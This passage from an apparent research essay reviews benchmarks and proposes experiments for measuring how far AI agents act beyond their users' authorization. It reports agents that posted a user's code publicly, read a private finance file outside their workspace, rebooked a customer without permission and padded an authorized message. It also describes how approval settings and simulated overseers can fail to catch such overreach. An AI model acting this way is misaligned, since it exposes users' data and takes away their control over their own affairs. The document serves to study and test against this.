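She would also need the agent to succeed far more than half the time before she stopped checking. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It adds that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. For example, a check that every supplier got a reply would pass an agent that also deleted the bank's letters to the owner.

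Lassiter and Bent make a similar complaint about the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which combines nine benchmarks but measures only specific skills, such as solving programming problems.

### Three ways to measure autonomy itself

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It works like this:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5, the most autonomous.
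2. If it fails, a user joins in but only approves or rejects actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still fails, the user does more in each further round until the agent passes.
4. The user logs every intervention, and the evaluators assign a level from the logs.

The user can be a person or another AI. A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so evaluators can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

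This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, which can differ from how much freedom it has. Suppose set-up A runs on a weak model that gets half its replies wrong. It still sends every reply without asking, but it would fail the first round and be placed at a lower level. A better model would move it to level 5 without the owner changing any settings. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' argument that autonomy is separate from capability. Evaluators could fix this by also recording what the agent did without asking permission in the first round, whether or not it passed.

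Evaluators can inspect an agent's code without running it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source kit for making agents. Three researchers searched each program for particular settings, then rated it low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, where it runs, how its agents call each other, how often it consults a person, and what its user can see. Seven of the ten never consulted the user, and eight could run arbitrary code.

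Inspection is safe, takes little effort, and suits permissions and approval settings well. But the raters agreed much less about actions (0.30) than about human involvement (0.65), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Developers can add their own tools, which makes it hard to list everything an application can do.

A setting can also provide less oversight than its name suggests. AutoGen's "always" setting makes an agent request a person's input after every step, so Cihon and colleagues count it as low autonomy. But the agent may continue after a delay if its developer supplied an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also left initiative out of their scoring. An inspector could add it by listing scheduled jobs and rules about incoming messages, but would miss any job the agent creates later.

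The third method is to measure agents in real use, as Anthropic did with its customers' tool calls. Ideally, the harness would log what started each run, what the agent read, which approvals it requested and what it changed. Investigators would then classify a random sample of runs, including those where nothing went wrong. Of the three methods, only this one shows how people actually use an agent's settings. It is weaker evidence about what those settings cause, because people may remove approval mainly for work where mistakes do little harm.

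### AuthorizationBench

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues published a more direct test. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* introduces AuthorizationBench, which tests whether agents stay within their instructions when nothing stops them from going further.

Researchers turned 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its user's instructions into tasks, each with a list of unauthorized actions. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to make 286 tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a code error and consult a forum. One agent found the right fix but also posted the user's code on the forum from the user's account.

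Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at both low and high reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before acting. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused anything outside the task. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdict on overreach in 97.

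Agents overreached in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The overall rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

Task completion and overreach were also uncorrelated across the 24 configurations, so a capability score would not have predicted which agents exceeded their instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, but GLM 5.3 overreached in 24% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15%.

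In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under everyday pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than when malicious text pushed them to (17.6%). The true rates may be higher, because the judge checked only for the actions on each task's list.

Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It is still only a correlation, because the agents decided when to ask. They might ask more often when a task has an obvious boundary, which is also easier to respect. Models that asked more often weren't always safer. GLM 5.3 asked in 30% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8%, yet GLM 5.3 overreached more often.

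Many questions also came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overreached, it first asked after it had already overreached. Moving those 214 runs to the group that didn't ask would widen the gap to 4.9% against 25.2%. But that comparison is biased the other way, because an agent that overreaches on its first step never had a chance to ask beforehand. To learn how much asking helps, testers would have to have the harness require a question in randomly chosen runs.

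Every run in AuthorizationBench starts with a user's instruction, so the benchmark doesn't test initiation, except where an agent takes on a new goal partway through a run. The paper uses the phrase "situational trigger" to mean a source of pressure on the agent, not an event that starts a run.

### Benchmarks for agents that nobody asked

Several 2026 benchmarks test agents without giving them a request. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) created calendars, messages, email and files for 50 invented people. At various points in each story, an agent saw the events so far, could search for more information, and then either took one action or did nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted 72.9% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of all the rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went too far.

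The annotators scored timing separately from how far the agent went, which is useful because a well-timed action can still exceed the agent's permission. In one story, the user authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Another added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected it as excessive.

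A good test also has to reward doing nothing when no help is needed. Qwen3.8-27B never stayed silent when it should have helped, but it stayed silent only 0.4% of the time, and annotators rejected 45% of its responses.

*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested a narrower question with clearer answers: whether agents could keep a user's timetable up to date from incoming chats. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed the timetable in 96.5% of the steps where no change was needed, and did nothing in 21.9% of the steps where one was. When the prompt made it first consider whether any response was necessary, its rate of needless changes fell to 40.8%. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may make fewer needless changes.

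In both benchmarks, the testing software wakes the agent at each step. The agent decides whether to adopt a goal, but not when to run. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly doesn't count a timer set by the user as the agent's own decision to step in.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) separates starting from approval most clearly. It records whether a user, an event or the agent's own review prompted the search for work, and separately records whether the agent only prepares something, suggests it or carries it out. Its test, Proactivity-Gym, runs each scenario for seven to ten simulated days, long enough for an early mistake to affect how the simulated user treats later help.

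### One test for each dimension

To test initiation, testers could leave an agent running for two simulated weeks without a request, as in set-up B during the owner's holiday. They would plant a few events that call for action among many that don't, and count the needless starts, the needed starts the agent missed and any jobs it scheduled for itself. They would then remove the owner's rule and check that the runs stop. The quiet periods are important because if an agent wakes 48 times a day and has real work waiting only twice, a 40.8% rate of needless action means about 19 unwanted interventions a day.

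To test information gathering, testers could plant unique, made-up secrets in messages and files that the task doesn't require. They would log what the agent opens and search everything it sends, including web addresses, for those secrets. This could catch cases like an AuthorizationBench run in which a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a quarterly target from its workspace, and it searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. The test should also include facts that the agent has to look up, or an agent that reads nothing would get a perfect score. In HALO, annotators accepted 59% of reminders from agents that had opened a file or record, and 41% of the others.

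Testing action autonomy means checking the harness and the approver separately. For the harness, a tester could refuse one action, ignore a second, and approve a third but alter its contents before it runs. None of the three should take effect, even by another route. Testers should check the approver with planted bad requests. To catch agents that ask about everything, testers could borrow the design of *AgentAbstain* (2026), which has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other.

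Scope of effect can be tested without the model, which prevents a well-behaved model from making dangerous permissions look safe. A tester can log in to a copy of the system with the agent's credentials and try the most harmful actions, such as emailing every customer, emptying the trash, or exceeding the spending cap through many small payments. Whatever works is within the agent's scope. The tester should then look for passwords the agent could read and try again with those.

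### An experiment with the model and tasks held fixed

These tests would describe a particular agent, but they wouldn't show which setting causes the most trouble. In the closest existing experiment, *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. In an airline task, an agent working alone rebooked a customer in the wrong cabin without authorization. It succeeded when it worked with a person as an equal partner and when the person led, though having the person lead took 50% more turns. Each level of participation changes the agent's prompt, its occasions to ask the person and the person's authority all at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of approval.

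A better experiment would use one model, one harness and one set of email tasks, and vary four settings independently.

| Setting | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Owner's request | Incoming message |
| Approval | Harness holds every send and deletion | None |
| Read access | Correspondence with one supplier | Whole mailbox |
| Permissions | Known suppliers, recoverable deletions | Any recipient, permanent deletions |

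This gives 16 combinations, two of which are set-ups A and B. The model should receive the same instructions whichever trigger starts it, because otherwise the experiment would also compare two prompts. Testers should measure attempted overreach, completed overreach and the resulting loss separately, because narrow permissions might prevent nearly all the damage without changing the number of attempts.

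Suppose a setting reduces overreach from 20% to 14%, roughly the gap that Zhang and colleagues found for asking. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of runs they need in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.14 \times 0.86)}{(0.20 - 0.14)^2} \approx 610.$$

Four separate experiments would take about 4,880 runs. Varying all four settings together takes only 1,220, or about 76 per combination, because every run contributes to all four comparisons. Testing whether the settings affect each other takes more runs. For example, detecting that approval helps by six percentage points more under one trigger than under the other would take roughly 4,900, about four times as many.

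The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task aren't. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in each configuration. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one run with overreach. Only 24% did, which suggests that an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Testers would learn more from hundreds of different tasks than from many repeats of a few.

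### Prompts that give the answer away, and users who never tire

A test can miss overreach if its prompt tells the agent exactly what it may touch. When Qu and colleagues removed such a statement from otherwise identical prompts, the overreach rate rose by 12 to 17 percentage points with every model they compared this way. AuthorizationBench was checked to make sure that nothing visible to the agent revealed the boundary. Since real users sometimes state limits, the proposed experiment should run some tasks both with and without such a statement, keeping the rest of the prompt identical.

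Simulated users are a bigger problem for testing approval. AuthorizationBench instructs its simulated user to refuse every unauthorized action the agent proposes, however many times it asks. Suppose an agent is about to take 100 bad actions and asks about 60 of them. A perfect simulated user stops all 60, so 40 go ahead. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with ordinary prompts approved 55% of bad requests. At that rate, another 33 would go ahead, for a total of 73. The simulated test would miss nearly half of those 73.

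Models may also misjudge how people feel about an agent that oversteps. Oh and colleagues found that when language models rated users' trust, the ratings mostly depended on whether the agent had done the work well. In a study with 30 people, trust fell sharply after an agent overstepped once, even though the outcome was correct.

Simulated users are good enough for quick comparisons between models, but the approval condition needs real people working at a normal pace for weeks. Someone who handles 40 requests each working day would see 600 in three weeks. If 2% of those were planted bad requests, each person would see 12, so collecting 610 would take about 51 people. The study would need more people than that, because someone who approves one bad request is probably more likely to approve the next.
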